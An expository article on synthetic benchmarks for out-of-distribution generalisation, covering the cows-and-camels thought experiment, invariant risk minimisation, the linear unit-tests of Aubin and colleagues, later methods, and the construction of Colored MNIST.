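# Synthetic Benchmarks for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation: Cows, Camels and What Such Tasks Can Test

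## The cows-and-camels problem and the ideas behind it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a trained model to predict well on data whose distribution differs from that of its training data, such as pictures from another country or scans from another hospital. Researchers study it partly with synthetic benchmarks, in which the designer decides which feature determines the label, which feature only accompanies it, and how the link between the accompanying feature and the label changes between training and test. The usual example is telling cows from camels.

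Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a thought experiment in which a neural network is trained on labelled photographs to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The trained network fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it reached its low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Training rewards any pattern that separates the two sets of photographs, and the colour of the ground separates them almost as well as the shape of the animal does and is probably easier to learn.

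### Where the example comes from

No one trained this network. Arjovsky and colleagues cite *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) for the idea, but that study contains cows on beaches and no camels. Its opening figure shows three photographs with the tags they received from Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service. For an Alpine pasture, Clarifai returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow at the seaside, its top tag was "no person", and the next four were about water, beaches and the outdoors. The third photograph was tagged "mammal" but not "cow". These pictures only illustrate the problem, and the paper describes the evidence then available that algorithms generalise poorly between datasets as "anecdotal".

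Beery and colleagues measured how well a classifier recognised animals in places it had not seen during training. They used 57,868 images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement, at 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained the classifier on images from ten places, then tested it on images taken at those places on other days and at nine new places. Excluding empty frames, its first guess was wrong for 19.06% of images from the familiar places and 41.04% from the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the difference.

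Beery and colleagues cut away much of the background by cropping each image to a box around the animal. The error fell to 8.14% at old places and 19.56% at new ones, so it was still more than twice as high at new places. If the background alone caused the gap, removing it should close the gap. A crop keeps the local light, the camera's image quality and a strip of ground around the animal's legs, however, so the background may still contribute. The result does suggest that the camera-trap gap involves more than a single shortcut.

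The camels, the desert and the story of a biased training set were therefore added in 2019. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, a survey of how researchers use the word "spurious", credit the example to Beery and colleagues "via" Arjovsky and colleagues. The bias does occur in real data. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), which describes images through a short list of word-like concepts, compares the camel and kangaroo classes of CIFAR100, a standard collection of small photographs, and finds the camels more often in deserts. A classifier could exploit that signal, but the comparison does not show that any classifier did.

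An earlier experiment has the same structure as the cows-and-camels story. In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) trained a network to recognise whether people in photographs of faces were wearing glasses. They degraded the training images so that people with glasses appeared in lower quality than people without. The network's error was 2% on new images with the same link between glasses and quality, and 65% on images with the link reversed. Random guessing would give an error of 50%, and one would expect an error well above that from a model that relies on image quality and hardly uses the glasses.

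### Environments, features and kinds of shift

An *environment* is one set of conditions under which someone collects data, with its own probability distribution $P(X^e, Y^e)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, where $e$ labels the environment. Photographs from one country or images from one camera trap could form an environment. An *invariant feature*, such as the animal's shape, has the same relation to the label in every environment considered. A *spurious feature*, such as the background, predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments.

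Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen had already made nearly the same distinction, between "core" and "style" features, and they noticed that it is not fixed. Whether grey is an integral part of an elephant, or a pink elephant would still be one, depends on which environments one has in mind. The definitions above also depend on the environments.

This use of "spurious" differs from the one in statistics, where a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tidal range and brightness at night, which are correlated because the phase of the moon drives both. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and useful for prediction. It would count as invariant as long as the moon drove both in every environment. Of the 287 machine-learning papers that Bell and Wang classified, only 12 used a causal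 definition, while 126 objected to a correlation on the grounds that it would not generalise.

With environments in place, one can say what a good predictor is. Write $\ell$ for the loss, a number that measures how wrong a single prediction is. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its average loss there, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by the environment where it does worst:

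$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment the predictor might face, including ones that nobody has observed. The training data come only from a smaller set, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$. This criterion scores a predictor by its worst environment, so if it relies on a shortcut that works in ninety-nine countries but fails badly in the hundredth, its score is the one from the hundredth.

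Whether a predictor can do well depends on which distributions $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ includes. If it included every conceivable distribution, any given correlation would break in some of them, and no predictor could do well. Bell and Wang complain that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely specify which distributions they mean, but anyone who designs a synthetic task has to specify them.

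Environments can differ in more than one way, and Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separated two. *Correlation shift* is a change between training and test in how a feature present in both is related to the label. *Diversity shift* is the appearance at test time of feature values that training did not contain, such as a new image style. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probability functions of the training and the test environment, and $\mathbf{z}$ a value of the features that do not determine the label. Ye and colleagues divide these values into a set $\mathcal{S}$ that occurs in only one of the two environments and a set $\mathcal{T}$ that occurs in both, and define

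$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(\mathbf{z}) - q(\mathbf{z})|\, d\mathbf{z}$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(\mathbf{z})\,q(\mathbf{z})} \sum_{y} |p(y \mid \mathbf{z}) - q(y \mid \mathbf{z})|\, d\mathbf{z}$$

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. Suppose that half of all pictures show grass and half show sand, in both training and test. In training, 90% of the animals on grass are cows and 90% of those on sand are camels; in the test, both figures drop to 10%. Then $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0.8 and $D_{\text{div}}$ is 0. If instead every test picture showed snow, $D_{\text{div}}$ would be 1 and $D_{\text{cor}}$ would be 0. The cow on the beach is mainly a case of correlation shift, since many training pictures show camels on sand, though the sea behind the cow may well be new.

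Ye and colleagues estimated diversity shift and correlation shift in a range of datasets. They found that diversity shift dominates in the Terra Incognita camera-trap images, whereas correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, a task with artificially coloured digits that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced. The cows-and-camels thought experiment and the camera-trap study it cites therefore illustrate different problems, and a method that handles one may not help with the other. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still sorts OOD problems by these two shifts, and *WildIng* (2026) pairs the Terra Incognita images with camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti to test recognition across continents.

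### What shuffling destroys

Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), minimises the average error over all training data pooled together. Its justification assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. People shuffle their data to make this assumption true. For example, MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, mixes samples that different writers produced under different conditions, so that its training and test sets contain similar blends of writers.

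Arjovsky and colleagues object that researchers, not nature, shuffle the data. In their example, cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. When the two collections are kept separate, the link between cows and grass is visibly strong but variable. Pooling equal amounts of both leaves a single figure of 85%, which doesn't show that variation, and a learner that minimises the pooled error will use the grass as far as it helps prediction.

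An algorithm cannot recover the lost labels from the pooled data alone by searching for a division along which some correlation varies. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) showed that learning invariant features without a given division into environments is impossible without further assumptions or information. Splitting the pool at random does not help, because both halves then follow the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting it by an arbitrary variable may create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance the algorithm is meant to find.

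### A chain of three variables

How much can go wrong with pooled data is easiest to see in a case with only three numbers per example. A *structural equation model* is a list of equations saying how each variable is produced from its causes and some independent noise. The one that Arjovsky and colleagues use is a chain in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 = N_1$$

$$Y = X_1 + N_Y$$

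$$X_2 = Y + N_2$$

The three noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero; $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance $\sigma^2$, and $N_2$ has variance 1. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations and so creates a new environment. In $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, Arjovsky and colleagues allow any change to the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$, and changes to the noise in $Y$ up to some finite limit, but the average value of $Y$ for any given value of its cause must stay the same. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

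Fitting a least-squares regression separately in each environment gives these coefficients:

| Predict $Y$ from | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ together | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the first row stays the same as $\sigma^2$ changes. In the regression on both variables, the weight on $X_2$ is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which grows with the noise. $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ with an error of variance 1, while $X_1$ differs from $Y$ by an error of variance $\sigma^2$. The noisier the link from $X_1$ to $Y$, the more a predictor gains by using $X_2$.

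Pooling equal amounts of data from both environments gives a rule with weight 0.94 on $X_2$ and 0.06 on $X_1$. This rule fits the training data very well, with a mean squared error of about 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second. The invariant rule, which predicts $Y$ by $X_1$ and ignores $X_2$, has errors of 10 and 20. But one of the interventions Arjovsky and colleagues mention fixes $X_2$ at a million, and the pooled rule then predicts about 940,000 for a quantity that usually lies within ten or so of zero. Since the intervention can be arbitrarily large, the pooled rule's worst-case risk is infinite. Intervening on $X_2$ does not affect the invariant rule's error, so its worst-case risk is the largest noise variance that $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ allows.

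Requiring invariance here therefore makes the error on the data at hand more than ten times larger. Whether that is worthwhile depends entirely on whether anything will ever change the equation for $X_2$. If nothing does and the noise stays high, the spurious feature predicts better.

Several obvious remedies fail on the same example. Minimising the error in the worst training environment instead of the average does not help, because Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors, and no weighting of these two brings the coefficient of $X_2$ below 0.91. Requiring features to have the same distribution everywhere, as many methods for adapting a model to a new domain do, would exclude $X_1$, whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Invariant causal prediction, an older technique from statistics, searches for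 variables whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment, but the correct rule fails this test because the noise in $Y$ changes between environments.

In one respect, the chain is harder for ERM than the cow problem. An animal's shape settles whether it is a cow, so some rule makes no mistakes in any environment, and a network trained by ERM could in principle find it after seeing enough cows on sand and camels on grass. Arjovsky and colleagues grant this in the dialogue that closes their paper, provided the data come from many environments. The imagined network fails because such pictures are scarce and the background is the simpler pattern. In the chain, no amount of data from the two training environments would stop ERM from relying on $X_2$, since $X_2$ contains information about $Y$ that $X_1$ lacks. Two synthetic tasks can both be called "cows and camels" and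 still differ in this respect.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The first row of the table suggests what to look for. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) seeks a representation of the data on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Let $\Phi$ be the representation, a function that turns an input into features, and $w$ the classifier that turns features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues then pose the problem

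$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

The objective is to minimise the total training error using only features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. For squared error and the usual classification loss, this means that a given value of the features implies the same average label in every environment where that value occurs. The animal's shape meets this condition, but grass does not, because the share of cows among the animals on grass differs from country to country.

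The condition contains an optimisation problem of its own for each environment, which makes it very hard to solve with a neural network. The practical version, IRMv1, folds the classifier into the representation, so that $\Phi$ outputs the prediction directly, and puts a penalty in place of the constraint:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

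The number $w$ multiplies every prediction and is fixed at 1. The gradient is the rate at which the error in environment $e$ would change as $w$ moved away from 1. It is zero when rescaling the predictions slightly would not reduce that error. Otherwise, a different classifier would do better in that environment, and the penalty grows. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

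On the chain, the gradient for the pooled rule is about +0.59 in the environment with variance 10, where slightly smaller predictions would reduce the error, and −0.59 in the environment with variance 20, where slightly larger ones would. ERM settles on this rule because the two gradients cancel in the sum. IRMv1 squares the gradients before adding them, so they cannot cancel. Only two linear rules bring the penalty to zero in both environments: the invariant rule and the useless rule that always predicts 0. Their errors, added over the two environments, are 30 and 60 respectively, so minimising the ordinary error term selects the invariant rule.

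The penalised objective ranks the invariant rule above the pooled rule only if $\lambda$ is large, above about 41. The pooled rule has a total error of less than 2, compared with 30 for the invariant rule. The formula does not specify this threshold. The objective is also non-convex, so training runs may end in different places depending on where they start. Agreement among the training environments also does not guarantee agreement in all the others. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it carries over in a linear setting with enough sufficiently different environments, but leave the nonlinear case open.

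They also tie the idea to causation. If the environments are all those that the permitted interventions can produce, the invariant predictor is the one that uses only the direct causes of $Y$. The causes are less clear for photographs. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen treat the class as the cause of the picture, since the cow existed before anyone photographed it, but add that the picture causes the label when a person looks at an existing picture and labels it. A character in Arjovsky and colleagues' dialogue argues that the second reading fits most image classification. The definitions of invariant and spurious features used here do not depend on which reading is right.

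### What the word "synthetic" buys

A synthetic dataset is generated from known equations, which nobody has for photographs. As *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, the designer fixes a causal graph, chooses which variables the environment acts on, and generates the data from structural equations that fit the graph. The designer therefore knows the right answer before training begins. In the chain, the correct weight on $X_2$ is zero, so one can read a trained model's weight and see how far off it is, whereas a camera-trap study provides only an error rate.

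Synthetic tasks also let researchers change one factor at a time. Between two camera traps, the light, the vegetation, the camera and the animals' habits all change together. In an enlarged version of the chain, with ten-dimensional variables, Arjovsky and colleagues could change one thing and hold the rest fixed. They switched a hidden common cause on or off, scrambled the inputs or left them plain, and let the environment alter the noise in either $Y$ or $X_2$, which makes eight variants. IRM recovered the most accurate weights across them, in most cases with errors orders of magnitude below those of ERM. However, IRM's inventors had built these tasks around the failure it was meant to repair. Later papers introduced similar tasks to test where such methods fail. One of them, *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), turns the cows, camels, grass and sand into a few lines of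 equations.

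## A cows-and-camels task written as equations

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, by Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, contains six small problems for checking whether a method learns an invariant feature and ignores a spurious one. The name comes from software engineering, where a unit test is a short program that checks one piece of a larger program. Three of the five authors had also worked on *Invariant Risk Minimization*, yet IRM comes close to the best achievable score on only two of the six problems, neither of which is the cows-and-camels problem.

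### The recipe

The problem called Example 2 replaces each photograph with ten numbers, five for the animal and five for the background. Let $a$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and let $b$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. Then

$$x_{\text{animal}} = 0.01\,(a\,\mathbf{1} + \varepsilon), \qquad x_{\text{background}} = b\,\mathbf{1} + \delta$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of five ones, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are independent normal noise with variance 0.1 in each of the five positions. The factor of 0.01 makes the animal a hundred times fainter than the background. The label is 1 if the five animal numbers add up to more than zero, and 0 otherwise. The noise is too small to matter here: it gives the sum the wrong sign less than once in a trillion examples, so the label is simply the animal.

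Two settings define an environment: the share of cows, $s$, and the probability, $p$, that an animal stands on its usual ground, which is grass for cows and sand for camels.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ground, $p$ | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Share of cows, $s$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Cow on grass, $ps$ | 0.285 | 0.485 | 0.693 |
| Cow on sand, $(1-p)s$ | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
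| Camel on sand, $p(1-s)$ | 0.665 | 0.485 | 0.297 |
| Camel on grass, $(1-p)(1-s)$ | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.003 |

The link between grass and cows is strong in every environment, but its strength varies. Cows make up 89% of the animals on grass in the first environment and more than 99% in the third. A method that compares environments could therefore detect this variation.

For the test, Aubin and colleagues generate new examples from the same three environments and then shuffle the background numbers within each environment, so that every animal gets the background of another, randomly chosen animal. Grass is as common as before, but it no longer indicates which animal is standing on it.

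Consider a rule that looks only at the background and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. In the first training environment it is right 95% of the time. At test, 30% of the animals are cows and 32% of the backgrounds are grass, independently of each other. The rule errs on cows that land on sand and on camels that land on grass:

$$0.30 \times 0.68 + 0.70 \times 0.32 = 0.428$$

The same calculation gives an error of 50% in the second environment and 42% in the third. These errors are near 50% because shuffling removes the link without reversing it. If we treat the background as simply grass or sand, the correlation shift in the first environment is 0.38 by the formula of Ye and colleagues, and the diversity shift is 0.

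### The other five problems

Example 1 is an enlarged version of the three-variable chain. Five causes produce five hidden intermediate values through a random matrix, these produce five effects through another random matrix, and the target is the average of the hidden values. The noise in the causes and in the hidden values changes between environments, which rules out invariant causal prediction and methods that match feature distributions, as in the chain. Methods that match features class by class do not easily apply either, because the target is continuous.

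Example 3 assigns the label by coin flip. In every environment, five invariant numbers average $+0.1$ for one class and $-0.1$ for the other. Five spurious numbers average $+\mu^e$ for one class and $-\mu^e$ for the other, where $\mu^e$ is a list of five values drawn separately for each environment from a standard normal distribution. The two classes are typically about ten times further apart in the spurious numbers than in the invariant ones. Within any one environment, a rule that uses only the spurious numbers makes practically no mistakes, while the invariant rule always makes a few because the classes overlap in the invariant numbers, so a learner has to accept a higher training error to get the invariant rule.

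Aubin and colleagues point out that the invariant rule in Example 3 is not causal. The label produces all ten features, and the invariant ones are those whose relation to the label never changes. A method that searched for the causes of the label would find none, even though a predictor that works in every environment exists. Arjovsky and colleagues had equated the invariant predictor with the one based on the causes of $Y$, but that result relied on environments that could change every equation except the one for $Y$. In Example 3, the equation for the invariant features also stays fixed.

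The remaining three problems, 1s, 2s and 3s, are "scrambled" versions. Aubin and colleagues multiply the ten numbers by a random rotation matrix, the same one in all environments, so that each number the learner receives mixes animal and background. A learner could solve the plain versions by trying subsets of the ten columns, but after scrambling no subset isolates the animal, and the learner must find the right weighted combination of columns. This is a very mild imitation of photographs, where no single pixel represents the animal.

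### Which methods passed

Aubin and colleagues compared ERM and IRMv1 with two other methods that use the division into environments. *Inter-environmental gradient alignment* (IGA) minimises the training error plus a penalty on how much the gradient of the error differs between environments. *AND-mask* changes a weight only if the gradient for that weight has the same sign in most environments. They also trained an *Oracle*, which is ERM on data whose spurious numbers are shuffled in training as well as in testing. The Oracle has no shortcut to learn, so its score shows roughly what a linear model can achieve on the task.

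Aubin and colleagues tried 20 random combinations of training settings for each method. Every run used 10,000 examples per environment and took 10,000 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. For each method, they kept the combination with the lowest error on validation data drawn the same way as the training data, with the spurious link intact. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times with fresh data. The following figures are test errors averaged over the three environments. They are mean squared errors for Examples 1 and 1s and shares of wrong answers for the others.

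| | ERM | IRMv1 | IGA | AND-mask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 13.36 | 11.15 | 17.47 | 10.59 | 10.42 |
| Example 1s | 13.33 | 11.06 | 17.68 | 11.24 | 10.45 |
| Example 2 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Example 2s | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Example 3s | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

IRMv1 and AND-mask come near the Oracle on Example 1 and its scrambled version. Nothing comes near it on the other four.

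The errors in each environment show what the methods learned in Example 2. On the plain version, IRMv1 and IGA have errors of 0.43, 0.50 and 0.42 in the three environments, the same as a rule that uses only the background. On the scrambled version, all four methods have these errors. Always answering "camel" would instead give errors of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, and random guessing would give 0.50 in every environment. ERM does slightly better on the plain version, with errors of 0.40, 0.47 and 0.40, so it seems to have learned to use the animal a little.

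Aubin and colleagues then varied the number of environments from two to ten. More environments helped most in Example 3, where IRMv1 and AND-mask approached the Oracle at about six. A fixed weighting of the five spurious numbers looks invariant if it separates the two classes by the same amount in every environment, so each environment adds one equation that the weights must satisfy. With three environments, there are three equations for five unknown weights, and many solutions. The training data then contain spurious rules that are accurate and perfectly invariant, and comparing the three environments cannot expose them. With six environments, there are six equations for the five weights and, in general, no solution. The failures in the table for Example 3 are therefore partly due to the data that the methods received.

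AND-mask lost its advantage in Example 3s regardless of the number of environments. It compares signs weight by weight, and after a rotation each weight affects both the invariant and the spurious numbers. Similarly, adding environments sharply reduced IGA's error in Example 2 but not in the scrambled version, Example 2s. IRMv1 did no worse after scrambling. But in both versions of Example 2, ERM did better than IRMv1 and AND-mask as the number of environments grew.

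Adding spurious dimensions while keeping three environments made every method worse in Example 3, as one would expect from the equation count. In Example 1, it did not hurt IRMv1 or AND-mask, but IGA failed as soon as there was one spurious dimension. In Example 2, errors rose until there were as many background dimensions as animal dimensions.

### Two recipes that do not match their results

As printed, Example 3 gives the noise a variance of 0.1, or a standard deviation of about 0.32. The best invariant rule adds up the five invariant numbers. Their sum averages $\pm 0.5$ with a standard deviation of 0.71, so it has the wrong sign about 24% of the time. The Oracle can use only these five numbers, yet the table lists its error as 0.00.

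The likely explanation is that the experiments used 0.1 as the standard deviation. The invariant rule would then err about 1.3% of the time. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reran the tests and found an Oracle error of 0.01, which is consistent with that rate. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, also give the noise in Example 3 a standard deviation of 0.1. Even with this standard deviation, the 0.00 in the original table is a little too low.

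Example 1 has the same problem, but the Oracle's errors resolve it. The recipe lists noise variances of 0.1, 1.5 and 2 and defines the target as an average of five hidden values, which would give the invariant rule errors of 0.02, 0.3 and 0.4. The Oracle's errors are 0.05, 11.27 and 19.93. If 0.1, 1.5 and 2 are instead standard deviations and the target is the sum of the five values, the expected errors are 0.05, 11.25 and 20, which match the Oracle's too closely to be a coincidence.

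None of this changes the ranking of the methods. But anyone who programmed Example 3 from the printed formulas would get a much harder task, in which even the correct solution gets a quarter of the examples wrong, and could not compare their results with the published ones.

### Does Example 2 require invariance?

Aubin and colleagues remark that reaching zero error with the animal numbers alone "requires learning large weights", and that gradient descent and most forms of regularisation make this difficult. This difficulty deserves more than a remark because it affects what the test measures.

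If a linear model gives the same weight to each of the five animal numbers and ignores the background, a cow contributes only 0.05 times that weight to the model's output. The model's training loss (the usual logistic loss) falls below that of the best background rule only when the animal weights reach about 39. The background rule needs weights of only about 0.7. A penalty on the sum of squared weights, a standard form of regularisation, would therefore be about 3,000 times as large for the animal rule. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so if the learning rate is 0.001, 10,000 steps can move a weight by only about 10.

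So the optimiser favours the background for a reason unrelated to whether the background is invariant. If ERM could run to the end, it would use the animal, because the animal rule makes no mistakes in training, while the background rule is wrong on 3% of the pooled examples. Minimising the training error would therefore also find the invariant rule here. But in Examples 1 and 3, as in the chain, even a perfect optimiser would use the spurious numbers.

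A version of ERM that does not depend on the optimiser makes the point clearer. Code the label as $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for camels, pool the three environments, and fit an ordinary least-squares regression on all ten numbers. Its solution has an exact formula and involves no step size. Write $\bar a$ for the average of the five animal numbers after multiplying them by 100, and $\bar b$ for the average of the five background numbers. Each has a variance of about 1.02. The covariance between them is 0.94, since an animal stands on its usual ground 97% of the time. The fitted rule is then approximately

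$$\hat{y} = 0.87\,\bar a + 0.12\,\bar b$$

For a cow on sand this gives about $0.87 - 0.12 = 0.75$, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The output is positive, so the prediction is "cow", and noise would practically never change it. The rule still puts some weight on the background, but not enough to change any answers. A nineteenth-century method that uses no information about environments therefore has essentially zero test error on a problem where IRMv1, IGA and AND-mask do no better than a grass detector.

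Scrambling does not change this result, because least-squares predictions stay the same under any invertible linear change of the inputs. Gradient descent does depend on such changes, so transforming the inputs first could help. In plain Example 2, dividing each column by its standard deviation, a routine step in data preparation, would put the animal and the background on the same scale. That would not work in Example 2s, where every column is mostly background. There one would have to *whiten* the data, which means rotating them to uncorrelated directions and then scaling each direction to the same variance. On whitened data, the first step of plain gradient descent from zero weights points along the least-squares solution. Either step would remove the obstacle in its example without using any information about environments.

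Making the animal inputs small and the background inputs large is still a reasonable way to represent the thought experiment in ten numbers. There, too, the network fails because colour is easier to learn than shape, even though some rule based on shape makes no mistakes. But no one knows a simple rescaling of photographs that makes shape as easy to learn as colour, whereas two lines of code can rescale the inputs in Example 2 to make the animal as easy to learn as the background. If a method passes Example 2, one should therefore check whether it compared environments or only handled badly scaled inputs better.

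### Later attempts

The results of Ahuja and colleagues fit this reading. They added a penalty on the variance of the model's output, reasoning that the best of several equally accurate predictors is the one that retains the least information about the input. With three environments, ERM with this penalty had an error of 0.00 on both versions of Example 2, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 for ERM alone. The penalised method minimises error and variance, and has no term that rewards agreement between environments.

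Their explanation is that the background adds variability to the output without adding accuracy. The calculation above suggests a more mundane explanation, which may be equivalent. A variance penalty keeps the outputs small, and for small outputs the logistic loss is almost quadratic, so the best rule is close to a scaled-down copy of the least-squares rule. That rule needs much smaller weights, which the optimiser can reach.

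Ahuja and colleagues also studied how fast gradient descent learns in a simpler cow-and-camel problem with one animal feature and one background feature. They proved that the ratio of the background weight to the animal weight goes to zero with or without the penalty, but very slowly without it. For example, when the two features agree 90% of the time, the ratio without the penalty is still at least 0.09 by the time the ratio with it has fallen to 0.001. The factor of 0.01 is therefore not the only cause of the slowness.

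The variance penalty helped little on the other problems. In Example 3 with three environments, every method tested had an error of 0.48 or 0.49. With six, the error fell to 0.14 for IRMv1 and 0.33 for ERM, but both had a standard deviation of 0.18 across repetitions, so single runs varied widely. IRMv1 also did better than the variance penalty in Example 1. Combining the two penalties gave an error of 0.00 in Example 2 with three environments, but 0.43 with six.

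Wang and colleagues avoided gradient-based searches for invariance. Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, computes the average input of one class in each environment. If the invariant features of cows are the same everywhere, these averages can differ only in spurious directions. The algorithm therefore keeps the directions in which the averages differ least and trains an ordinary classifier on them. It keeps as many directions as there are invariant dimensions, a number the user has to supply. Their second algorithm, ISR-Cov, instead compares how the inputs vary around their averages, and can work with only two environments.

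Wang and colleagues ran ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov on Examples 2, 2s, 3 and 3s with two to ten environments and 50 repetitions. In Examples 3 and 3s, ISR-Mean matched the Oracle once it had more than five environments, in line with the equation count, while IRMv1 needed more. ISR-Cov relies on differences in noise between environments, and the original Example 3 has none. In a variant where the spurious noise does differ, ISR-Cov matched the Oracle with two or more environments. This is good evidence that the algorithms work as predicted on data that closely follow the theory's assumptions.

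Both algorithms also matched the Oracle in Examples 2 and 2s with few environments, but here the scale of the animal numbers probably helped. The average background of a cow differs between environments in only one direction, from mostly grass to almost entirely grass. That leaves nine directions that look constant, of which the algorithm has to choose five. The animal directions fluctuate least from sample to sample, simply because their numbers are so small, and so they are the ones that look most constant. If so, the scaling that defeats IRMv1 is what lets subspace recovery succeed, and standardising the inputs would take that advantage away. (Wang and colleagues list the animal scale as 0.02 instead of 0.01, so their version of the task is also slightly easier for the gradient-based methods.)

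In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to more than two classes and to regression. They again reported better results than IRM on linear problems adapted from the unit tests.

Some of the original failures may reflect poor tuning rather than flaws in the methods. De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo, in *Enhancing Unit-tests for Invariance Discovery*, found that established algorithms can solve one of the problems with better-tuned settings. They proposed a harder set of tests, on which AND-mask did best. Two of them had helped invent AND-mask, and the three researchers limit the claim to the algorithms they evaluated and the settings they searched.

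Twenty random combinations of settings is a small number, and the results also depend on the rule for choosing among them. In Examples 1 and 3, validation data with the spurious link intact favour a model that uses the link. *CSIB*, szubing's public code repository for rerunning the tests, instead lets users choose settings on 20, 100 or 500 examples from the test distribution. A method that passes under that rule has already been tuned on a small sample of the shifted data it is supposed to handle.

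## Coloured digits, and how the choice of settings decides the result

The unit tests give a linear model ten numbers per example. The Colored MNIST task of Arjovsky and colleagues sets the same kind of problem with images and a neural network, and later papers on invariance have often used it as a first test. IRM's published accuracy in the test environment ranges from 10% to 70%, mostly because experimenters chose the training settings in different ways.

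### Building the task

The raw material is MNIST, whose images are grey. Arjovsky and colleagues turn each image into an example in four steps:

1. Give it a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. Copy the final label, and flip the copy with probability $p^e$, which depends on the environment.
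4. Colour the digit red if the copy is 1 and green if it is 0.

The probability $p^e$ is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Each training environment has 25,000 images. The digit's shape corresponds to the animal and its colour to the ground.

A model that reads every digit correctly and answers by shape alone is right 75% of the time in every environment, because the flips in step 2 do not depend on the environment. A model that answers by colour alone is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time at test.

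The two rules give different answers only when shape and colour point to different labels. Let $c$ be the probability that the colour matches the final label. In such a conflict, either the colour is right and the shape wrong, or the reverse, so

$$P(\text{colour right} \mid \text{conflict}) = \frac{0.25\,c}{0.25\,c + 0.75\,(1-c)}$$

| | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is right | 75% | 75% | 75% |
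| Colour is right | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape and colour conflict | 35% | 30% | 70% |
| Colour is right in a conflict | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

When colour and digit indicate different labels, colour is more often right in both training environments. The most accurate rule on the training data therefore always predicts the label from colour, and the digit affects only how confident the prediction should be. At test, such disagreements are twice as common, and colour is wrong in 96% of them. The formulas of Ye and colleagues give a correlation shift of about 0.75 between the pooled training data and the test data, and a diversity shift of 0 because both colours and all ten digits occur in every environment.

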